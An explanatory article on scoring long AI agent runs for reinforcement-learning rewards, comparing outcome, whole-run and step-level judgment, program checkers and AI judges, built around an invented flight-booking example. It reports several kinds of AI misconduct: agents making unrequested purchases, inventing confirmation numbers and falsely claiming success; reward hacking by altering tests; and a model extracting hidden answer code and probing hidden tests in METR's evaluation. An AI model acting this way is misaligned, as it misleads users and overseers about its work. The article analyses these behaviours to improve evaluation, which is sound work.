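# Evaluating Long Agent Trajectories for Reward Feedback

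## What an agent trajectory is and how a judgment of it becomes a reward

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by searching a database, clicking through a website, running code or sending an email. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is given a numerical score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An agent's attempt can involve several hundred actions, rather than the single answer a chatbot gives, and a person or a program has to score the whole sequence, called a trajectory. This has to be done well and efficiently enough for a model to learn from the scores.

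### The record of a run

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt at a task. In each step, or turn, the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot, the text of a page or the output of a command, then reasons about what to do and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation. The action is often a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, represents a run as a repeated sequence of reasoning, tool call and returned observation that ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns.

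*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 expert-labelled runs by web agents, expresses the same idea as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o is the observed state of the browser, r the agent's reasoning and a its action. Each observation depends on the action before it, so a wrong click at one step changes everything the agent sees at the next. The agent produces the r's and a's, while the environment produces the o's. An evaluator who wants to know what happened should put more weight on the o's, because the rest is the agent's account of itself.

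Runs vary widely in length. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected tool-use runs of 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe runs ranging from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for longer workflows. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a step in a computer-use run may be a single click, and one tool call can do the job of ten clicks.

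The end of a transcript can also differ from the final state of the environment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls that final state the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript. In its example, a flight-booking agent announces a booking at the end of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

### One run, twelve steps

The example from here on is an invented, slightly more awkward flight booking. A user asks an agent to move Ms Ito's flight to 14 May and email her the ticket.

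| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Searches for the booking | Lists of bookings |
| 4 | Opens a record | Another passenger's details |
| 5 | Goes back | The list again |
| 6–8 | Finds the right booking and sets the date | Ms Ito's booking, now for 14 May |
| 9 | Adds travel insurance that nobody requested | A total 18 dollars higher |
| 10 | Pays | A payment confirmation |
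| 11 | Sends the email | A notice that the email has gone |
| 12 | Reports success, without mentioning the insurance | The run ends |

An outcome judgment depends only on whether the agent achieved the goal. A trajectory-level judgment gives the whole run one score, which the detour at step 4 and the purchase at step 9 can lower. A step-level judgment labels each of the twelve steps separately, and would presumably mark step 4 as a mistake that the agent repaired and step 9 as one that it didn't.

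Two careful reviewers can read the same log correctly and still disagree about the outcome, one giving it a 1 and the other a 0, because they follow different guidelines. Rosset and colleagues define a successful outcome as one where a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they assume that such a user would not forgive an unrequested purchase, such as a warranty that the agent adds to a product. Ms Ito's run fails under that guideline. Lù and colleagues ask their annotators about success and side effects separately, and an agent that buys extra items gets a side-effect flag whether or not it completed the task, so the run could well pass under their guideline, with a flag.

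### What the reviewer has to look at

Someone reviewing a chat answer may need to look up a fact, but she has the whole question and reply in front of her. A reviewer who saw only step 12 of Ms Ito's run would be in the same position, and would probably pass it.

Benchmarks for reward models, the models that produce training scores, were developed around that simpler case. Wang and colleagues compare several by the unit an evaluator judges: a single response in RewardBench 2, a single tool call in FC-RewardBench and a single step in Agent-RewardBench. Their own benchmark uses the whole trajectory, because an evaluator judging a narrower unit can miss problems such as a fluent final answer that contradicts what the tool returned. The insurance purchase in step 9 would also pass a check that only tested whether the tool call was well formed, since it names a real tool and gives it valid arguments.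 The error is visible only when the call is compared with the user's request.

A reviewer of the full run has much more evidence. Lù and colleagues built an interface that showed annotators the goal at the top and then, for every step, the agent's reasoning, its action and a screenshot with the relevant element marked. When the screenshots were not enough, annotators could consult the environment and the accessibility tree, a text outline of what a page contains. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use runs, annotators likewise review the entire run, with each screenshot paired with the agent's thought and action. The labelling and re-checking took roughly 800 human hours.

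But more evidence does not make a trajectory easier to judge. Rosset and colleagues point out that the decisive frame may be one screenshot in the middle of a long run. A reviewer who skims to the end will miss it. In Ms Ito's case, that frame is the checkout page at step 9, where the total goes up by 18 dollars. The agent's reasoning appears beside each action, and a reviewer can easily adopt its interpretation of the action, which may be wrong.

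Some of what matters may also be missing from the log. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues that recorded observations leave out any state nobody captured, so a verifier has to go back into the environment and collect more evidence. The notice at step 11 shows that an email went out, but not whether the new ticket or the old one was attached.

### Three ways a verdict trains a model

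The evaluator may be a person, a checker (a program with fixed tests) or an AI judge (a language model instructed to assess the run). In each case, there are three common ways to use its verdict to change the agent.

The simplest way to use these judgments in training is to sample several runs per task, keep the ones judged successful and fine-tune the model to imitate them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning and describes it as a standard way to train agents. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), researchers ran 157 scenarios 10 times each, and an AI judge accepted 1,078 of the 1,570 runs. The researchers split the accepted runs into 5,017 training examples, each consisting of the history up to some point and the agent's next message or tool call. The model learns to produce only its own messages and tool calls. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026),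 a system for training tool-using agents, tool outputs stay in the context, but the model is not trained to imitate them.

Filtering keeps or discards a whole run. If Ms Ito's run passes, the model trains on step 9 as an example of good behaviour and step 12 as an example of a good report. If it fails, filtering discards the competent search and date change along with the insurance. This may waste many good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that at most 24% of the steps in unsuccessful runs were mistakes, although this figure comes from a manual review of only 20 runs.

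The second way uses comparisons. An evaluator prefers one run to another at the same task, and training makes the preferred run more likely relative to the other. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model so that the model being trained does not drift too far from it. AgentQ, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), samples several runs per task, scores each one, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest, updates the model, and repeats with fresh runs. The model now also learns from rejected runs, by moving away from them. But as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes, when the preference rests on the final outcome, every action in a run gets the same supervision, whatever it contributed.

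*Davinci-Tool* narrows the comparison to a single decision. The system restores the environment to a saved state, tries different next actions from there, lets the model finish each branch, and keeps a pair only when the verified results differ. This produced 1,150 pairs, compared with 30,395 demonstrations for fine-tuning. In Ms Ito's booking, one branch would buy the insurance at step 9 and another would go straight to payment. If the verifier checks only the date and the email, both branches pass and the system discards the pair, so the comparison provides no feedback on the insurance.

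The third way is reinforcement learning on a score. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the score is 1 or 0, based on tests of the environment's state at the end of the run, regardless of how the agent got there. A common family of algorithms samples a group of runs at one task and subtracts the group's average score from each run's score. The difference, called the advantage, scales the update. If the agent tries Ms Ito's task four times and only the run in the table passes, the average is 0.25, so that run has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have an advantage of -0.25. In the simplest version of the method, all twelve steps of the passing run then become more likely, including the insurance step.

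*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) spells out how sparse this signal is. The reward attaches to the last token of the run (a token is a word or piece of a word), and every earlier token gets zero. One number has to account for twelve steps here, and for three hundred in a long workflow. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds the same complaint across the field, that a single reward or pass/fail check gives the learner less information as the task gets longer.

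Reinforcement learning also exposes the evaluator's errors more than a single round of filtering does, because the model keeps producing new runs, which shift towards whatever earned reward in the last round. If the evaluator overlooks small purchases, and runs that contain them happen to score well, the agent will make more of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. An evaluator error that happens to raise the score is enough to cause it, even if the agent is not scheming.

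### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

The evaluator's errors affect all three methods, so it matters how often it accepts failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones. For example, if 40 of 100 runs truly succeeded, an evaluator might accept 32 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 failures.

Its precision, the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded, is 32 out of 44, or 73%. Its recall, the share of true successes that it accepted, is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of failures that it accepted, is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

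Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern bad runs that the evaluator accepts, but precision falls as tasks get harder even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. If the same evaluator judges 100 runs of which only 10 succeeded, it accepts 8 good runs and 18 bad ones, and its precision drops to 31%. An agent starting on a difficult set of tasks fails most of the time, so even a false positive rate that looks tolerable can fill the training data with failures.

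Lù and colleagues prioritize precision because rejection fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate whatever runs the evaluator accepts, and in reinforcement learning false positives add noise to the update. Low recall is less harmful because it only wastes good runs. None of the 12 AI judges they tested, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Evaluators can also reject too many good runs. On one set of 140 runs, Rosset and colleagues' verifier had a false positive rate of only 1% on outcomes, but it rejected 32% of the runs that human annotators had passed.

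These measures all need a trusted answer to compare against, and usually that answer comes from human reviewers, who disagree with each other. The obvious way to check them is to count how often two reviewers give the same verdict. That count flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

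A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. It can go below zero.

Two reviewers can agree on most runs and still disagree on most of the runs that either of them passes. Suppose each passes 10 of the same 100 runs, and they agree on 90. They both pass 5 runs, both fail 85, and split on the other 10. If they assigned their passes at random, both would pass a given run with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would fail it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that at least one of them passes, and those runs matter most for training.

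Kappa has its own weakness in lopsided samples, where a single label can change it sharply. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), a human and an AI annotator reviewed 251 candidate queries for a benchmark and agreed on whether to keep 250 of them, which gives 99.6% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.665. The human had rejected one query and the AI annotator two, including that one. If the human had instead rejected a query that the AI annotator kept, raw agreement would still have been 98.8%, but kappa would have dropped to about zero. A high kappa also doesn't show that two reviewers are right, because they agree even when both miss the insurance at step 9.

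## Choosing whether to judge the result, the whole run or each step

An evaluator first has to decide whether to judge the outcome, the whole run or each step. An agent judged only on outcomes can behave badly on the way to the goal. If it is judged only on steps, it can earn many rewards without finishing the job.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes process supervision from outcome supervision by what the learner receives. If the action at step h earns a true reward r_h, the learner receives each r_h separately under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision. If eleven of Ms Ito's twelve steps earn 1 and the other earns 0, the sum is 11 no matter which step was the bad one.

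More detailed labels take more work. An outcome label takes almost no work if a program can check the end state. For a trajectory-level score, a reviewer usually has to read the log, and for step labels she must also judge each step separately. A thousand runs like Ms Ito's would need 1,000 trajectory-level scores or 12,000 step labels.

### Four versions of the booking

All three kinds of judgment agree on a clean success but differ on the other runs below. In the blocked run, the airline's site asks for a password the user never supplied, so the agent stops and explains the problem. The insurance run is the original one. In the last run, the agent buys no insurance, but at step 11 it emails the ticket to the wrong address and then reports success. The scores out of 10 are illustrative.

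| Run | Outcome | Whole run | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success, with no detour and no insurance | Pass | 10 | All right |
| Blocked by a login wall | Fail | 7 | All right |
| Insurance added | Fail, or pass with a side-effect flag | 4 | 4 wrong but repaired; 9 and 12 wrong |
| Email misdirected at step 11 | Fail | 5 | 4 wrong but repaired; 11 and 12 wrong |

Judging only the outcome gives both the blocked run and the run with the misdirected email a zero, although one agent made no mistakes and the other sent a passenger's ticket to a stranger. If other attempts at the task did better, that zero also makes the model less likely to repeat the correct date change and payment from the run with the misdirected email. The whole-run score separates the two cases, but a 5 doesn't identify the email as the problem.

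Step labels show where a run went wrong, but averaging them can produce misleading scores. The blocked run scores 100%, the same as the clean success. The insurance run and the misdirected email both score nine steps out of twelve, even though an 18-dollar purchase and a lost ticket are not equally serious. Someone still has to decide how much each step matters and whether the job got done.

### Credit for a blocked agent

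The blocked agent should get no outcome credit, because it hasn't moved Ms Ito's flight. Passing the run would teach the model that stopping is as good as finishing. But the agent controls only its own actions, and when it met an obstacle it couldn't legitimately remove, it responded as a user would want. Process credit lets training reinforce that behaviour.

Suppose a group-based reinforcement learning method calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the run's score. The agent attempts the task four times and meets the login wall every time. It reports the problem honestly once and invents a confirmation number the other three times. If only the outcome is scored, all four runs get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the difference. If the evaluator accepts one invented confirmation number as real, that run gets an advantage of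 0.75 and the honest run gets -0.25, so training would favor the invention over the honest report. With process scores of 0.8 for the honest run and 0.2 for each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the honest run gets the highest advantage, 0.45.

An agent given process credit may learn to give up at the first obstacle. So a reviewer has to confirm that the obstacle was real and that the agent had no permitted way around it, such as looking up the booking with a reference number the user had supplied.

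Some evaluators go further and also give a blocked agent credit for the outcome. In *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft paper on browser agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) revised the WebTailBench benchmark to do this. The old verifier penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page even when continuing meant making up the customer's details. In the new version, stopping there counts as success if the agent lacks the information to continue legitimately. That is reasonable in a test where no user is available to answer questions, but if used as the reward for Ms Ito's booking, it would give credit for an unfinished job.

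The same benchmark measures both process success, which requires the right intermediate steps, and outcome success, which also requires the right final state. Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had almost identical process success, at 69.5% and 69.2%. Their outcome success was 35.0% and 45.1%, a difference that a developer comparing them on process alone would have missed.

### Two experiments in mathematics

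Much of the argument for judging steps comes from experiments on mathematics problems, where the steps are lines of reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared judging steps with judging final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one mistake.

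In the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer and repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% for outcome and 22.3% for process, even though the outcome version needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human-provided labels per question, compared with hundreds for the worked solutions. Trace error was 19.8% for outcome and 11.4% for process, so the outcome-trained model more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

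The trace figures are noisy, though, because judging individual steps was hard even in grade-school arithmetic. Two people rated each solution, and 19.8% is the average of their results. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

Uesato and colleagues also compared rewards in training. They built an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They trained the process model on human labels for 9,856 steps. In each row below, a reward model also picks the final solution from 96 samples.

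| Starting point | Reward in training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | Answer key | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer key | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

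Once the model had been trained to imitate human solutions, the choice of reward made little difference to trace error. Without that training, replacing the answer key with an outcome reward model cut trace error by more than half. The reward model had learned only from final answers, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned to judge steps because recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer.

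Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger advantage for process feedback. They worked at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH, and paid people to label solutions line by line up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They tested each reward model by having it choose one solution to each problem from a large sample. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

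The outcome model was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions as the process model, whose training set favoured convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions for both methods, with the large process model labelling them instead of humans. Process feedback still gave better results at every dataset size. They think Uesato and colleagues found no gap in final-answer accuracy because a small amount of process feedback does about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

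Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer.

### Why the results transfer imperfectly to agents

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly discourages bad steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker elsewhere, because an agent can get a good rating by behaving badly, for example by manipulating a user into reporting satisfaction. In Ms Ito's booking, the insurance doesn't stop the agent from changing the date or sending the email. Outcome rewards may therefore discourage an agent's bad steps less than they did in arithmetic.

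Step labels are also harder to define for agents than for algebra, where each line is either valid or invalid. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is not clear-cut whether an agent's individual action is correct, and researchers have to estimate this from what eventually happens. For example, opening the first of three similar bookings may be a sensible way to look for Ms Ito's, even if it turns out to be somebody else's. The paper instead uses a program to check each step against fixed rules about the type of data it should produce. This requires no human labels but, like other format checks, would miss the insurance purchase.

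Agents can also undo their mistakes, and the conventions from mathematics handle this badly. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and they counted any step the solver would have to undo as a major mistake. If step 4 of Ms Ito's booking counts as one, their convention marks it and every later step as incorrect, including step 5, where the agent goes back.

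Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying together each step's probability of being correct. If every step has a 99% chance of being correct, a 12-step run scores 0.89 and a 300-step run scores 0.05. An evaluator that used this formula on agents would tend to prefer short runs, even when a longer one was more careful.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. For agents, completeness is the harder requirement to meet. A check on Ms Ito's travel date and email, for example, is reliable but incomplete because it leaves out the bill. Process feedback requires reviewers to understand the work well enough to recognise good steps, and they may mark down an unfamiliar route that would have succeeded.

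Another reason given for judging actions separately is to discourage tampering. Suppose an agent alters a test at step 3 so that it passes at step 12. An outcome reward reinforces both actions. If a reviewer instead rates step 3 on its own merits, and later events don't change that rating, the pass at step 12 doesn't increase the reward for step 3.

### When the agent cheats to get the result

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code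 that detailed the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

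The model's behaviour was the same in every row. An evaluator looking only at the final result might count the cheating attempts as successes. This makes the estimate more than twenty times higher than under METR's standard method, which counts them as failures. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The same choice arises when these verdicts are used as rewards. Accepting runs in which the agent cheated trains the model to cheat. Failing them discourages cheating if the evaluator catches it, which usually requires reading how the agent got its answer. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and could likewise remove many of the hardest tasks from a training set.

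### Combining several filters

A developer can also require a run to pass several judgments. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5, a family of small browser agents, on runs produced by a larger model, GPT-5.4, and kept only the runs that passed three filters.

The first filter checks correctness differently on live and simulated sites. On live sites, an AI judge scores the process against a rubric written for the task, and the run needs at least 0.8 to pass. On simulated sites, the researchers can inspect the database. When a task should change something, they compare the database before and after the run, which would reveal the insurance, and an AI judge decides whether the intended change happened and nothing else did. For tasks that only look something up, they compare the agent's answer with one prepared in advance.

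The second filter checks efficiency, because a model that imitates a correct but inefficient run learns to waste steps too. An AI judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates the run from 1 to 5, and only runs rated 4 or 5 pass.

The third filter covers critical points, where an agent should pause and consult the user. An AI judge considers whether the user has authorised any irreversible action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal information. Each of the eight possible combinations has its own expected behaviour. A request to book a room, for example, is not by itself permission to submit the booking. Likewise, the agent should have asked Ms Ito's user before paying at step 10, so even the clean success in the table above would fail if the agent paid without asking.

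Requiring all three discards good runs, but runs produced by a model are cheap to replace. An earlier version of the pipeline cost roughly a dollar per task. Fara-1.5 also learns by imitating the accepted runs, without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't get repeated chances to adapt to the errors the filters miss.

On live sites, however, the correctness filter relies on the process score, and a run can score well on process and still fail the task. On WebTailBench, the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 reached 64.5% process success but only 32.3% outcome success. The larger model that produced the training runs is more capable, so the gap may well be smaller in the training data.

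Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. WebTailBench scores runs with a rubric judge from the same research as the live-site filter, and the same 0.8 threshold. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the filter works. Fara-1.5 also improved on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark with a different judge, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% and its predecessor 34.1%. But the researchers also introduced a stronger model to produce the runs and added the simulated sites, so it isn't clear how much of that gain came from the filters.

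## Checking the end result with programs, AI judges and fresh inspection

Once someone has written a checker, running it usually takes fewer resources than any other way of judging an outcome. It's fast, and its result doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done. But it tests only the conditions its author thought of, and agents often finish a task in a way the author didn't expect.

### How a checker decides

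The simplest checkers compare the agent's answer with a stored string. Others query a database, open a saved file or read the URL of the page where the agent stopped. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which call the new code and compare its results with the expected ones.

For Ms Ito's booking, a checker could look up her booking reference in the airline's database, compare the travel date with 14 May, and search the outgoing mail for a message to her with an attachment. The insurance run passes because neither condition covers the bill. If the airline changes dates by cancelling the old booking and issuing a new one, the checker fails an agent that did everything right, because the old reference is now cancelled. The checker's author could fix both errors by testing the total price and searching by passenger name, but would have to anticipate problems like these for every task.

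SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, checks an agent's work with tests from open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue reported in one of these projects, and the tests come from the change that resolved it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent fixes the problem. The rest pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The agent has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

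### Tests that reject correct code

Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Many flawed problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362.

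In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description didn't specify. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover all three bugs that the developers fixed in the same change.

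Such tests can distort training as well as waste good attempts. Suppose an agent solves the type-hint task four times, using a different function name each time. If one of the names happens to be get_annotation, training reinforces that attempt and makes the other three solutions less likely, even though they are equally good.

A model is most likely to choose the right name if its training data included the original fix. OpenAI found evidence of this in GPT-5.2's solutions to 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, which it had recalled from a later version of the software. Rewarding that run would train the model to recall old fixes.

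OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the tests and read the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

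The Pro audit also found tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tests because it started from problems that o3 often failed. For training, lenient tests are probably the more serious flaw, since they reward unfinished work. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

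### Correct desktop runs that scripts rejected

OSWorld is a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script checks the result of each one. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these scripts with human judgment on 361 tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. Two annotators then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed, about 159 in total. One found 37 that were actually correct and the other found 35, with 34 in common, so roughly a fifth of the failed runs had succeeded.

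Some of the scripts accepted only one method. When a task asked for Chrome's language to be set to Korean, the agent used shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script marked the attempt as a failure. Other scripts had an incomplete list of answers. When asked to name a photo after the mountain it showed, the agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg", "Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In a third group, the task instructions were ambiguous. One task asked for a new column in a table that used columns A and B. The agent put it in D, but the script checked only C, where a strict user might also have expected it.

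These errors also distort any evaluation that treats the scripts as the truth. Cui and colleagues built an AI verifier whose precision was 79.2% when measured against the scripts and 94.0% against the human labels. Most of its apparent false positives were correct runs that the scripts had rejected.

### Checkers and AI judges on the same web runs

An AI judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, which should help in these cases. To compare the two kinds of evaluator, Lù and colleagues collected 351 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from online shopping and forum posts to IT administration. Agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL produced 1,302 runs, and six experts who study web agents labelled them. A second annotator also labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, one of the benchmarks, and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

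The benchmarks' own checkers had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they rejected almost half of the successful runs. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the right park in a full sentence.

The judges had higher recall than the checkers but lower precision. Their recall ranged from 71.5% to 89.8%, and the most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision. For every 100 runs that truly succeeded, the checkers accepted about 56 successes and 11 failures, while the GPT-4o judge accepted about 83 successes and 36 failures. A developer who used that judge instead of the checkers to select training data would get about 50% more good runs, but more than three times as many bad ones.

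Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how often an agent succeeds. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | Checker | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The checker's scores are too low and the judge's are too high, and the size of the error varies by agent. Both methods rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead, so averaging their scores with each other would not correct the ranking.

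The results also depended on the task. The GPT-4o judge had 94.6% precision on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, and 63.0% on its harder successor, WorkArena++. The checkers had 100% precision on WorkArena and 25% on AssistantBench, which uses live websites.

The judges in this comparison ran on models from early 2025 or before, and newer models probably judge better. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged OSWorld runs from their last 15 screenshots and the full list of actions. Its precision against human labels was 87.7% on runs by a strong agent and 74.8% on runs by a much weaker one. Part of that drop is expected, as in the earlier example with 100 runs, because the weaker agent fails more often and so gives the judge more failures to accept by mistake. Better models don't fix the checkers' errors, which remain until somebody rewrites the scripts.

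### Judges that accept the agent's account

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and described four kinds. All their examples are failed runs that the judge marked as successful, and in most of them it had accepted the agent's own account of what happened.

Sometimes the agent had misread the page. In one case, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column, and the agent opened one from the first row while writing in its reasoning that this was the right position. The judge had no screenshot to check the agent's description against, and it passed the run.

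In other cases the agent falsely claimed success. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then said the filter had worked. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.

Judges also missed details of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

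The remaining kind of mistake concerns what an action means. An agent found the driving time a user had asked for, but then used the action for reporting a task as impossible, so the user never got an answer. This judge passed the run even though it could see the screenshot with the travel time.

Showing the final page to a judge built on GPT-4o mini improved its precision only slightly. Precision was 60.7% when the judge saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, 64.5% with the final screenshot added, and 62.1% with both the screenshot and a text outline of the page added. This suggests that the judge relied mostly on the agent's account even when it had better evidence.

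Developers can remove some of that account. Cui and colleagues have a model summarise each step before verification. The summary keeps what the agent saw and did but omits its plans and interpretations. Without the summaries, their verifier's accuracy barely changed on the strong agent's runs but fell from 85.0% to 82.8% on the weak agent's. In Ms Ito's run, the summary would include the insurance purchase but omit any reason the agent gave for it, and it would still not show which ticket was attached to the email.

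### Evaluators that inspect the environment

To settle that question, an evaluator has to open the sent message. Some evaluators can now do this because they are agents themselves, with tools for inspecting the environment after the original agent has finished. Checking a result is often easier than producing it. For example, changing Ms Ito's booking takes twelve steps, while looking it up takes perhaps two.

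Cui and colleagues' verifier starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and the summary of the agent's actions. If these are enough to reach a verdict, it gives one. Otherwise it retrieves earlier screenshots. If those are not enough either, it runs commands, executes code or clicks through the applications itself.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5's OSWorld runs, this verifier matched the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the judge that read the recent screenshots and full action list. Both used the same model. The verifier took an average of 17.4 steps per verdict, while the agent took 28.5 to do the task.

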